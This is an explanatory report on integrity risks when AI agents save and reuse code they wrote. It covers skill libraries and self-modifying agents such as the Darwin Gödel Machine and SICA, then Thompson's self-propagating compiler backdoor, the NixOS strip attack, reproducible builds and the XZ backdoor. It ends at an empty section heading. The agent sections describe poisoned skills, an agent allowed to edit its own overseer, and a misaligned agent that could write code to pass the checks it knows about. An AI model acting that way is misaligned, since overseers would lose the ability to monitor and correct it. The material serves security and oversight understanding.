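# Integrity risks when AI agents write the code they will later run

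## How do AI agents come to run code they wrote themselves?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it read files, execute commands and act over many steps. Many agents write programs, and some keep part of what they write for later use: a script that worked, a written procedure or, in a few research systems, a new version of the agent's own program. Reusing this material saves effort but raises a question of integrity, which in computer security means that code changes only in ways its owner has approved. A flaw or a backdoor (a hidden function that serves someone other than the owner) in the saved material can run again in unrelated tasks, and the agent may copy it into later work. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler could similarly copy a backdoor into new versions of itself.

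The model at the centre of an agent is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The scaffold is the program around the model that passes it text and carries out the actions it requests, together with the standing instructions that accompany every task. A tool is a function that the scaffold offers to the model, such as one that edits a file or runs a command on the operating system. Changing the weights takes training data and a lot of computing power, but the scaffold is ordinary code in ordinary files, so an agent with an editing tool and access to those files can change it. For this reason, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, expected the first agents that truly improve themselves to be coding agents.

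Because an agent's weights are fixed, it also keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the information is saved in a file. Much of what agents store for themselves is meant to work around this limit.

### Skills as code and skills as instructions

A skill is a stored, reusable piece of code or written procedure that an agent loads for later tasks. The agent retrieves skills from a persistent store called a skill library, and can add new ones to it. Researchers and companies use the term differently. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on skill libraries, uses "skill" only for executable tools that the agent itself wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, use it for a folder that must contain a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and may also contain scripts. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* treats a skill without code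 as the default and advises adding scripts only where a task needs deterministic behaviour or outside tooling.

Code skills run the same steps every time, and a developer can test them like any other program. With an instruction skill, the model reads text and then writes code or issues commands based on it, perhaps differently each time. A harmful instruction skill may therefore contain no harmful code for a scanner to find.

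In practice, a skill can combine instructions and code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF forms that includes a Python script for extracting the form fields. The agent can run the script without loading it into the model's context. Instruction files can also trigger commands. In Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, one example SKILL.md has a line containing a shell command. Claude Code runs the command and replaces the line with the output before the file reaches the model.

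### The write, store and reuse loop

Most later skill libraries follow the design of Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a system that played the video game Minecraft by writing programs. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, without changing the model's weights. Voyager stored everything it learned in its library as JavaScript functions with names like craftStoneShovel() and combatZombieWithSword().

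In each turn of the loop, GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's situation, such as crafting a stone shovel. A cheaper model drafts a general suggestion for doing it, and the system uses that suggestion, together with feedback from the game, to search the library. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the five closest skills. The system includes those five in the prompt when GPT-4 writes a new function. The prompt also has an instruction to make the function generic, because "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions".

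The system then runs the function. If the game reports that two more planks are needed, or the interpreter reports that no item named "acacia axe" exists, the system sends that message back to GPT-4, which tries again. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the character's current state and judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, the system stores the function in its library, indexed by an embedding of its description. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task.

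Wang and colleagues tested the library by putting Voyager into a fresh world with an empty inventory and giving it four unfamiliar tasks. Voyager solved all four in every attempt, with between a fifth and a half fewer rounds of prompting than a version without the library. AutoGPT, an unrelated agent, solved none of the tasks on its own, but solved three at least once when given Voyager's library. A stored skill can therefore help an agent that had no part in writing it, but a bad skill can also spread to other agents this way.

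Before Voyager stores a function, its critic checks the state of the game after the function has run, but doesn't check what else the function did. That hardly matters in Minecraft, but in an agent with access to a company's files, the same test would accept any function that finishes the job, even if it also does something harmful.

Wu and colleagues describe the loop in coding agents in nearly the same terms and add that a retrieved skill can affect the result in two ways. The agent can call the skill by name, which runs the old code. It can also write a new skill using the old code as a model, and the new skill may then repeat parts of the old one under another name.

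### What current coding agents keep

Commercial agents do less of this than Voyager did. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts each session by reading CLAUDE.md files, which users write, and auto memory, which the agent writes itself. Auto memory is on by default and stores build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences in a folder on the user's machine. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file, whichever comes first. These are plain text files that the user can open, edit or delete. The model treats them as context and isn't guaranteed to follow them.

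Claude Code can also write skills. Its /run-skill-generator command gets a project running from a clean environment, then commits the install commands, settings and launch script that worked to the project as a skill. Other agents working in the same repository then follow that skill. The /verify command, which builds and runs an application to confirm that a code change works as intended, can similarly record its own procedure as a skill. According to Anthropic, if that skill is at the top level of a repository, it replaces the version of /verify that ships with the product. The agent's changes are then checked using a procedure that the agent wrote. A user still has to invoke it, and colleagues can review the file in the repository.

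Codex is more conservative by default. Its memory feature, which turns earlier conversations into local files for use in later ones, is off until the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. One setting excludes conversations that used web search or other external tools, which blocks an obvious way for text from strangers to enter the memory files. Codex also has a built-in skill for creating other skills, and since June 2026 its Mac app has been able to watch a user carry out a workflow and write a SKILL.md from it (Vaughan, 2026, *Record and Replay*).

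Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, comes closest to Voyager's full loop. It creates a skill when it solves a hard problem, loads the skill when a similar task comes up and, according to its documentation, *Hermes Agent*, improves skills during use. In a 2025 article on skills, Anthropic said it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own, so the gap between research and products here seems to be more about timing than principle.

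### Agents that edit their own scaffold

A self-modifying agent goes further and edits its own scaffold or tools to produce its next version. A mild form already exists in industry. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) points out that later versions of Claude Code were substantially written by Claude Code, with human review. Three research systems remove most of the human involvement, and Roesner and Kohno attack all three.

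The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Since such proofs are out of reach for real agents, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, put a test score in place of the proof. They began with one simple agent, the seed from which every later version descends, which had a frozen model and two tools, one for shell commands and one for editing files. Each iteration then ran through these steps:

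1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some.
2. A model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark run and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and implements it in a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting child attempts a set of benchmark problems. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent.

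Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must make a requested change to an existing code repository. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original scaffold. The changes still helped after the model that wrote them was replaced. Replacing the model would not by itself remove a bad change from the scaffold either.

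The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, drops the branching. The best agent so far always writes the next version, and "best" has an explicit formula:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300))

Here the score is the fraction of the benchmark solved, cost is in dollars per problem and time is in seconds; a run that hits the time limit has its value halved. Cost and time make up half the weight, and no term measures whether the code is secure. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in total, the score on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems rose from 17% to 53%, with some sharp dips. SICA also has an overseer, a second model that checks about every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and can cancel the run. Robeyns and colleagues let the agent edit the overseer's code along with everything else.

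The Darwin Gödel Machine turns logs into proposals using a fixed procedure that its designers wrote with coding in mind. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, it could not change the model, the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents. Hyperagents improved their score on Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several languages, from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly matching the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also improved at tasks far from coding, such as predicting which research papers a conference would accept. The meta agents' improvements to their own procedure included adding a persistent memory, so a self-modifying agent may build itself a memory store that its designers never planned.

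The headline gains come from 2024 models and probably overstate what self-editing adds today. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists a newer system, Live-SWE-agent, that writes its own tools during a task and improves from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Robeyns and colleagues likewise found little improvement on reasoning questions that the underlying model already answered well.

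### Compilers, hashes and signatures

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of processor instructions that is very hard for people to read. Anyone who inspects the source and then runs the binary trusts the compiler to have translated it faithfully. The compiler is itself a binary produced by an earlier compiler, often an earlier version of itself. Thompson's attack exploits that trust. Agents mostly write Python, JavaScript, shell scripts or plain instructions, which the author doesn't have to compile separately.

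A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file does. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes one byte, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key approved a file's exact bytes. A provenance record is a signed statement of what an artifact was made from, by which process and when. A file that was already harmful when someone first hashed and signed it can pass all of these checks.

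### Three origins of subversion

Subversion here means any change, whatever its cause, that makes code act against its owner's interest while appearing to do its job. An outsider can start it without access to the model or the scaffold, by steering the agent through a skill published in a shared library or a benchmark that the agent trains itself against.

Stored code can also be unsafe because of an honest mistake. For example, if a script fails to fetch a web page because the server's security certificate is invalid, the agent might switch off the certificate check. The script then works, so the agent stores it, and every later task that reuses it connects without checking the certificate.

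The agent may instead pursue an aim that its owner does not share, because training gave the model that aim or because repeated selection on a benchmark favoured it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a self-improvement loop could amplify such misalignment over successive generations, though they found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents their system produced. This origin has the least direct evidence and would be the hardest to check for, because an agent with its own aim, unlike a careless one, could deliberately write code to pass the checks it knows about.

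## How can a backdoor survive in a compiler whose source code is clean?

A reviewer who reads only a compiler's source code has not checked the older compiler that compiled it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained in three stages how an attacker can exploit this. The first two stages are harmless programming tricks, and the third combines them into the attack.

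### A program that prints itself

Stage one is a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. The obvious attempt fails, because a program that prints a fixed text has to contain that text, and the text would then have to contain the instruction that prints it, and so on without end. The solution is to store most of the program as a piece of data with a gap in it, and to use the data twice, once as the code to print and once to fill the gap. The same trick works in English:

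Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following the instruction reproduces the whole line. A program that reproduces its own source code this way is called a quine. Thompson pointed out that a quine can also copy any amount of extra material, which in his attack is a backdoor.

### A compiler that "learns"

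The Unix C compiler is itself a C program, so an earlier version of the compiler translates each new one. In C, a backslash and a letter stand for an invisible character, such as \n for a new line. The compiler has to replace \n with the number the computer uses for a new line. In the compiler's own source, the rule for this amounts to "on finding \n, return \n". The rule works, even though it looks circular, because the binary that translates it already contains the number.

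Suppose a programmer wants to add \v, for a vertical tab. The rule "on finding \v, return \v" fails, because the current binary has no number for \v. The programmer looks the number up, writes "on finding \v, return 11" and compiles that. Once the new binary is in place, the programmer can change the 11 in the source to \v. Thompson called this process "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". The number 11 no longer appears anywhere in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the binary that built it.

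### Two generations of the attack

In stage three, Thompson changed the compiler to check whether it was compiling login, the Unix program that asks for a password. If so, it produced a login binary that accepted either the user's password or one Thompson had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second check, for the source of the compiler itself. When that check succeeded, the compiler used the trick from stage one to insert both additions into the new compiler binary. After compiling this version once, he could restore the clean source, just as the programmer could delete the 11.

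Let B(S) be the binary that compiler B produces from source S. H is a compiler binary with no backdoor, "altered" is the compiler source with Thompson's additions, and "clean" is the same source without them.

| Build | What a reviewer finds in the source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H(altered) = T1 | both additions | subverted compiler |
| T1(clean) = T2 | nothing | subverted compiler |
| T2(clean) = T3 | nothing | subverted compiler |
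| T3(login) | nothing | login program with a backdoor |

The attacker needs source code containing the backdoor only for the first build and can delete it afterwards. The resulting compiler binary inserts the backdoor again whenever it compiles the compiler's clean source. An honest compiler would turn the same source into another honest compiler, so reading the source can't show which binary is installed. Recompiling everything from clean source doesn't help, because the subverted binary does the recompiling.

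A reviewer could examine the binary instead, but a binary has many more instructions than its source has lines, and usually lacks the names and comments that make source readable. Automated checking is also limited, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. As Skrimstad (2018) explains in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Checkers can still handle restricted cases. Silva and Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, built one for a subset of C. It computes one number from the source and another from the compiled code, and the two match only if the compiled code contains all the statements of the source and no others.

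A mathematical proof that a compiler is correct doesn't by itself rule out a backdoor, because the proven compiler must also be compiled. The C compiler CompCert comes with such a proof, but Silva and Pereira note that its guarantees are void if someone has tampered with the CompCert binary.

### The earlier warning and Thompson's trial

Thompson took the idea from an Air Force critique of Multics, an operating system that preceded Unix, and said he could no longer find the document. As Skrimstad recounts, it was a 1974 security evaluation by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. They had planted ordinary backdoors, which they called trap doors, directly in Multics binaries. Such a change disappears when someone recompiles the program from source, and they had to move one of their own trap doors for that reason. A trap door in the PL/I compiler would survive, because most of the privileged core of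 Multics was written in PL/I and the compiler could put the backdoor back at every recompilation. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so it could do the same to its own next version. Karger and Schell only described this attack, but they judged it "quite practical to implement".

Thompson did implement the attack. In 2023 he sent his original code to Russ Cox, a developer of the programming language Go. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) reports that it consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script, and dates from between June 1974 and June 1975. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the backdoored one 12,918. When he rebuilt the backdoored compiler from clean source, it was again 12,918 bytes. Anyone with a clean copy would have seen the difference in size, but a user who had only ever had the backdoored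 compiler would have had nothing to compare it with.

Thompson also tried the attack on colleagues, by arranging for another group at Bell Labs to copy his compiler. The group's login program acquired the backdoor, but a bug in the self-copying code added one byte to a stored string each time the compiler compiled itself, and the group noticed that the compiler kept growing. They eventually ended up with a clean compiler, though Thompson says they never found out what the problem had been.

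### What can end the chain

To pass the backdoor on, a subverted compiler has to recognise the compiler's source, which in practice it does by looking for particular pieces of text. If developers rewrite those pieces for unrelated reasons, the check fails, the subverted compiler translates the new source faithfully, and the next binary is clean. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, point out that this can stop the backdoor without exposing it, so the victims may never learn they had one.

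Skrimstad ran into the same limit when he built a working attack on the official Go compiler for his master's thesis. The attack worked only on version 1.11beta1, the newest at the time, because the relevant source code had been different in earlier versions. He chose Go because he wanted a widely used compiler that compiles itself and gives the same output every time. The main Haskell compiler didn't meet those requirements, and the Rust compiler took about half an hour to build. His harmless payload made a program that should have printed "Hello, World!" print "There is a trap door." instead. The infected compiler passed this change on through several recompilations from clean source.

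How long a real attack would last depends on how often the relevant code changes. Skrimstad argues that much of a large compiler stays the same for years, so a backdoor could persist through many releases. An attacker needs to recognise only one or a few compilers, so it doesn't matter that no program can recognise every possible one. Skrimstad's experiment covers a single version, so it can't show how long a backdoor would survive across releases.

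Developers can also make the chain of compilers easier to check. Cox explains that each version of Go can be built with an earlier release, back to Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C. Anyone can therefore reproduce the current compiler without running a Go binary supplied by someone else, but they still have to trust the C compiler that builds Go 1.4.

As of 2018, Skrimstad knew of no case of the full attack being used outside a demonstration. He describes two related attacks that did spread. The Induc virus copied itself into library files that the Delphi compiler adds to every program, so programs compiled on an infected machine carried the virus to other machines. XcodeGhost, found in 2015, was a tampered copy of Apple's development tools that circulated in China. By one security team's count, it put hidden code into at least 3,418 iPhone apps, including the messaging app WeChat, without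 their developers' knowledge. Neither attack depended on a compiler that compromises the next version of itself. Cox suggests that attackers may not bother with that step because most users run binaries without any source, or download code from strangers that almost nobody checks, and so can be attacked much more easily in other ways.

### A backdoor carried by an ordinary utility

Malka and colleagues showed in July 2026 that an ordinary utility, not just a compiler, can carry this kind of attack. They used strip, a standard program that removes debugging information and other unneeded data from finished binaries and neither reads nor produces source code. Their result makes the attack more relevant to the scripts that AI agents write.

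The attack targeted NixOS, a version of Linux that its maintainers build from recipes that specify each program's source code and the steps for building it. Compiling a compiler requires an existing compiler, so the process starts from a seed of roughly twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler, a command shell and strip. The build system uses the seed to compile the same tools from source over several stages, then uses the new tools to build everything else. By default, it runs strip on every package after compiling it. The final tools no longer need the seed to run.

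In their threat model, the attacker can replace one program in the seed but can't change any recipe or source code. An attacker might replace the program by breaking into the system that produces the seed, abusing the right to update the seed, or persuading the maintainers to accept a new one.

Suppose the seed contains a tampered strip, strip0. An untampered compiler translates strip's clean source code into a clean binary, strip1. The build system then runs strip0 on strip1, as it would on any other program, and strip0 adds its payload. A later stage compiles strip2, and the tampered strip1 adds the payload to it. This continues up to the copy used to build the rest of the system, even though the compiler works correctly at every stage.

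Malka and colleagues identify three conditions that a tool has to meet to spread in this way:

1. The build process trusts the tool before it has built the tool from source.
2. An earlier copy of the tool modifies a newly built copy.
3. The modified copy later performs the same operation on its own successor.

The link from one copy to the next is called the successor edge. In Thompson's attack, this link exists because the compiler compiles new versions of itself. But the conditions don't require a compiler. Here the link exists because strip, a utility that removes symbols from binaries, is run on new versions of itself.

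Few tools meet all three conditions. Among the nearly forty seed utilities that the NixOS build calls directly, the only other clear case found was patchelf, which adjusts the library paths in finished programs. The copying tools install and cp could plausibly carry a backdoor, depending on how each package installs its files. Others, such as make, sed, tar and gzip, meet only the first condition, because they don't normally rewrite finished programs. The risk therefore depends less on whether a tool is in the seed than on whether it can modify its own replacement.

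To measure the attack's reach, researchers built the complete NixOS graphical installer with the tampered seed. The payload only made each infected program print a fixed message when a user started it. The installer contained 1,199 packages, with 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line. Of these, 3,790 printed the message, including programs written in C, C++, Rust, Go and Python. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe disables `strip`. Every package built successfully. No functional test failed, because those tests check whether programs do their job, and each infected program ran normally after the payload finished.

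This version is also more robust than Thompson's in one respect, because developers could rewrite strip's source completely without stopping it. The payload never looks at source code and checks only whether it is running as part of strip. It does depend on the build process running strip, so a distribution that doesn't do this by default would break this particular chain.

The prototype ignores shared libraries and works on only one type of processor, and Malka and colleagues tested only one revision of one distribution. They also deliberately made it easy to detect. A real attacker could let the payload spread only from one copy of strip to the next until it reached its target, possibly years later. One response is to shrink the seed until a person can check it by hand, as Jansen (2025) did for NixOS.

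### Thompson's moral

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He based this on a narrower claim, that checking source code, however thoroughly, can't protect a user from an untrustworthy tool that later handles it. He used the compiler only as an example, and said that an assembler, a loader or processor microcode would have served as well. He added that the lower the level, the harder the backdoor is to detect. The strip experiment supports his view that the problem extends beyond compilers.

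Thompson argued that reading a compiler's source code can't rule out a backdoor. His argument leaves open what people can learn by comparing binaries, for example through diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds a compiler with the help of an independent one. The lecture doesn't show that such a backdoor is undetectable, since his colleagues at Bell Labs noticed that something was wrong with their compiler. Thompson also didn't claim that the compilers people use contain backdoors, and when someone asked him in 2023 whether he had one in every copy of Linux, he said no.

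The rule is impossible to follow literally, because nobody writes all of their own software and designs their own processor. The lecture's subtitle is more practical, suggesting that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. But the Bell Labs group had good reason to trust Thompson, and he gave them a compiler with a backdoor.

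## What does it prove when independent builds come out identical?

Someone who can't read a binary can still check it by having other people build the same source code and comparing the results. This works only if honest builders get identical files, and by default they often don't. The Reproducible Builds project, which began within the Linux distribution Debian, tries to remove these accidental differences. Its stated purpose is to let several outside parties agree on whether anyone compromised a build (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

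Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with "the same source code, build environment and build instructions" can recreate the specified files bit for bit. The source is usually a particular revision of a project. The environment covers the compiler and other tools, their exact versions, and settings such as the system language. Whoever claims that a build is reproducible decides which of these matter and which outputs must match, typically programs, packages or disk images but not build logs. People compare the outputs' hashes, so a single different byte counts as a failure.

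### Why honest builds differ

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date into the file. | The build sets a fixed date in a variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, and tools use that instead of the clock. |
| File order | The disk lists a folder's files in no fixed order, and a tool packs them in that order. | The tool sorts the list first. |
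| Build path | The compiler records the folder it worked in, such as /home/anna/project. | Everyone builds in the same folder, or the compiler replaces the path with a neutral one. |
| Parallelism | Several processes run at once, and a tool writes their results in the order they finish. | The tool collects the results and writes them in a fixed order. |

*Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) lists "timestamps" six times among the common reasons builds differ, then build paths, then everything else. In at least one large collection, the measured share of failures caused by timestamps is lower than that list suggests. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt packages from nixpkgs, the collection behind NixOS, and traced about 15% of the failures to embedded build dates.

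One faulty tool can affect thousands of packages. In Arch Linux, old versions of the packaging tool stored files in varying order. *Reproducible builds progress report #3* (McRae, 2020) describes how the developers fixed this with large rebuilds. Arch Linux also had trouble with Java packages because they contained the build time. Other distributions were already running a program after each build to remove or correct those times. That program rewrites finished packages, so it needs as much trust as strip did in the NixOS attack.

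None of these fixes would make a language model write the same script twice, because it usually picks its words partly at random.

### Three builders, three hashes

Suppose a project publishes the source code of a password manager and a finished binary. Anna and Ben each download the source, install the compiler version the project used, and build the program. The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

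| Published | Anna | Ben | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6e1f | 6e1f | 6e1f | The published binary is what this source and these tools produce. |
| a940 | 6e1f | 6e1f | Something affected the published binary that didn't affect Anna's or Ben's. |
| a940 | 6e1f | 73c2 | The build isn't reproducible yet, so the comparison says little. |

In the second case, the project's build server may have added a backdoor, or only its own name. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that even harmless differences can take real work to investigate. A program called diffoscope helps by unpacking both files and showing where they differ. The majority isn't necessarily right, since Anna and Ben could both have downloaded a tampered compiler while the project had a clean one. The glossary entry *Reproducible Build*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, treats a deviation as suspect and worth examining.

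When all three hashes match, nobody has tampered with just one of the builds. This rules out attacks like the SolarWinds compromise, which Malka and colleagues cite. A hidden program on the company's build system waited for the compiler to start and then altered a source file, so the shipped binary no longer matched the code in the repository. If the build had been reproducible, a rebuild on another machine would have given a different hash.

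A match adds less confidence the more the builders have in common. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any one of three builders. If the builders are independent, the chance of compromising all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But suppose they all download the same compiler, and there is a 0.1% chance that the attacker has tampered with it. The chance that all three are compromised rises to about one in a thousand, and adding ten more builders who use that compiler hardly changes it.

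A match also doesn't show whether the source code is any good. Levsen himself points out that insecure software is still insecure if it builds reproducibly.

Independent builders may not start from the same source code. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) compared the sources released on Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, with those behind independent builds by Google and Oracle. It examined 85 releases of 28 popular packages where the sources weren't equivalent. The main cause of the differences was add-ons that generate more code during the build, which others find hard to reproduce.

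### How much software passes

When Debian first rebuilt its packages on a large scale in September 2013, 24% were reproducible. By January 2014, fixes to a few widely shared tools had raised that to 67%, according to *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs were reproducible in forky, the version under development, and 95.6% in trixie, the current stable release.

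Levsen's figures come from a service that tries to recreate the packages Debian distributes, using a record of the original build environment. A separate service varies the build conditions to find hidden causes of difference. Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's packages as reproducible on that test. Only the first service can show that a file on Debian's servers matches its source.

Debian began to enforce reproducibility on 9 May 2026. *Bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) says that Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers added in a later message that maintainers can ask for an exception. Older packages that already failed the test can stay for now. Levsen calls reaching 100% reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical".

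The most recent full count for NixOS covers its minimal installer and everything needed to build it. In February 2025, 2,551 of those 2,641 components (96.6%) were reproducible. Testers built each component twice, at different times and on different hardware, but they note that this can't prove a package will always come out the same. *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO* (Engelen, December 2025) reports reproducing the installer for release 25.11, starting from a 2020 NixOS system and using almost none of the project's prebuilt packages, but a few packages, notably Go, still began as binaries from their own developers.

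Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* lists 86.7% of the whole distribution and 96.2% of its core packages as reproducible. Some of the failures may be false alarms. In April 2026, forum user tropicalia (2026) listed several packages in *Reproducible status* that were marked as failures but appeared to reproduce on the user's own machine.

The few percent of builds that don't match matter because an attacker could hide a change among differences that people assume are harmless. Levsen ends his list of causes by saying that there might be backdoors among them.

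### What a rebuild would have shown about XZ

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools used throughout Linux. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained its maintainer's trust and the right to publish releases. In early 2024, this person put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On some distributions, including Debian and Fedora, the remote login program indirectly loads liblzma, the XZ library. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and investigated.

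Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found the two parts of the attack in different places. The harmful machine code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The commands that unpacked it during the build were only in the release archives, which Jia Tan had prepared separately. Many distributions build from such archives. Freund noted in a follow-up that building directly from the repository left the backdoor out.

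Comparing the archive with the repository could therefore have exposed the extra commands, most of them in build-to-host.m4, but not the test files, which were the same in both places. The comparison also produces many false alarms. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that maintainers often add manuals and generated setup scripts to their archives, so legitimate archives differ from their repositories too. The database project PostgreSQL avoids this problem by making its archive reproducible, so anyone can check it by regenerating it.

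If two builders had each done an ordinary rebuild of XZ from Jia Tan's archive under the right conditions, they would have got the same backdoored library and the same hash. Malka found that XZ built reproducibly in all 17 versions of nixpkgs he tested from 2017 to 2023.

Malka proposed building XZ twice, once from the release archive and once from GitHub's snapshot of the repository, and comparing the two libraries. They were identical for a clean version and, at first, for the backdoored version 5.6.1, because the backdoor activated only in Debian or RPM package builds and NixOS uses neither format. Malka then set a variable that made the build look like an RPM build. The library from the archive was then 258 kilobytes and the other 210, and the larger one contained a function that investigators had already linked to the backdoor. A routine check on NixOS would have missed the attack, but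 the same check on Debian or Fedora would probably have found it.

Even this test works only if the attacker keeps part of the attack out of the repository. Jia Tan could have committed the extra commands there too, at the risk that another developer would read them. Both builds would then have contained the backdoor. The test also misses a harmful script that an AI agent has saved in a project, because everyone who builds from that project gets the script and a matching hash.

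Comparing independent builds can help against attacks like SolarWinds, where the source in the repository was clean but the build machine was compromised. The usual comparison would not have caught XZ, because the bad version would have passed. After XZ, openSUSE's Rust maintainer argued in a blog post, *Reproducible Builds* (2024), that reproducible builds do nothing for supply-chain security and take a lot of time and money. The security claim is right about XZ but too broad, since it ignores attacks on the build machine. Arch Linux has since changed what it builds from. In a 2026 talk, *transparent sources for arch linux packages*, one of its contributors presented the move to more transparent sources as a response to recent supply-chain attacks.

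### When every builder has the same bad compiler

Builders normally have to use the same compiler to get identical files. Debian's rebuilding service, for example, uses the build record to recreate the original environment, including the compiler. If that compiler contains Thompson's backdoor, every honest builder will reproduce it.

In the notation of the earlier table, T2 is a subverted compiler and "clean" is source code with nothing wrong in it. Debian, Anna and Ben each run T2(clean) and get T3, which is also subverted, so all three hashes match. The same applies in principle to the tampered strip. Malka and colleagues point out that a rebuild from the same seed reproduces its hidden code bit for bit. Matching hashes show that the tools produced the same output, so builders need some other reason to believe that the tools have not been subverted.

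Diverse double-compiling can provide an independent check by using a second compiler. Bootstrappable builds instead replace the large binary seed with one small enough for a person to read.

### Shrinking the seed

A conventional seed contains a full C compiler and its supporting tools. It is about 250 megabytes, according to a developer's notes, *guix bootstrap* (2023), which is too much for anyone to check by hand. In 2023, the distribution GNU Guix switched to a seed of 357 bytes, about a thirtieth the size of Thompson's clean compiler. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a graph of more than 22,000 packages that all trace back to this one program.

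The program, hex0, converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and ignores comments. Given "48 69", it writes the two bytes that a computer displays as "Hi". Its own source code is a list of 357 such pairs, with comments explaining what they do, so a reader can compare the source with the binary one byte at a time without trusting a compiler. For this reason, GNU Guix counts the binary as source.

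From there, each tool builds a slightly more capable one. Hex0 builds hex1, and several more steps lead to assemblers, which let programmers write instructions as words instead of numbers. Those assemblers build M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet builds Mes, which includes a more complete C compiler, and later steps build the usual compilers. Every step starts from text that people can read. The version of NixOS used in the strip attack still started from a larger, conventional seed.

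Even with a tiny seed, users still have to trust the computer it runs on. Hex0 relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read and write its files, and a tampered kernel could change them as it does so. Guix also uses a ready-made copy of Guile, a programming language interpreter, to run the build. Nieuwenhuizen, who developed the new bootstrap, stressed that Guile isn't a seed for anything Guix builds, but Guile still controls the build.

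Another project, live-bootstrap, tries to include the kernel as well. By default it starts with a small kernel written in the language of hex0 and later builds a larger one from source. Its developers still need another computer to prepare the files, which they describe as an unsolved problem. None of these schemes covers the processor or its built-in software.

Someone also has to read the source code. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2024), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, argue that reproducible and bootstrappable builds can effectively eliminate compromises in the build process, but only when combined with independent, exhaustive and regular source audits. XZ shows how demanding that condition is. NixOS builds XZ early in its bootstrap, before it has the tool that would generate XZ's setup scripts, so its developers had to use the release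 archive, which already contained those scripts. Starting the bootstrap from a 357-byte seed would not have kept Jia Tan's version out.

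## How does a second compiler expose a subverted one?

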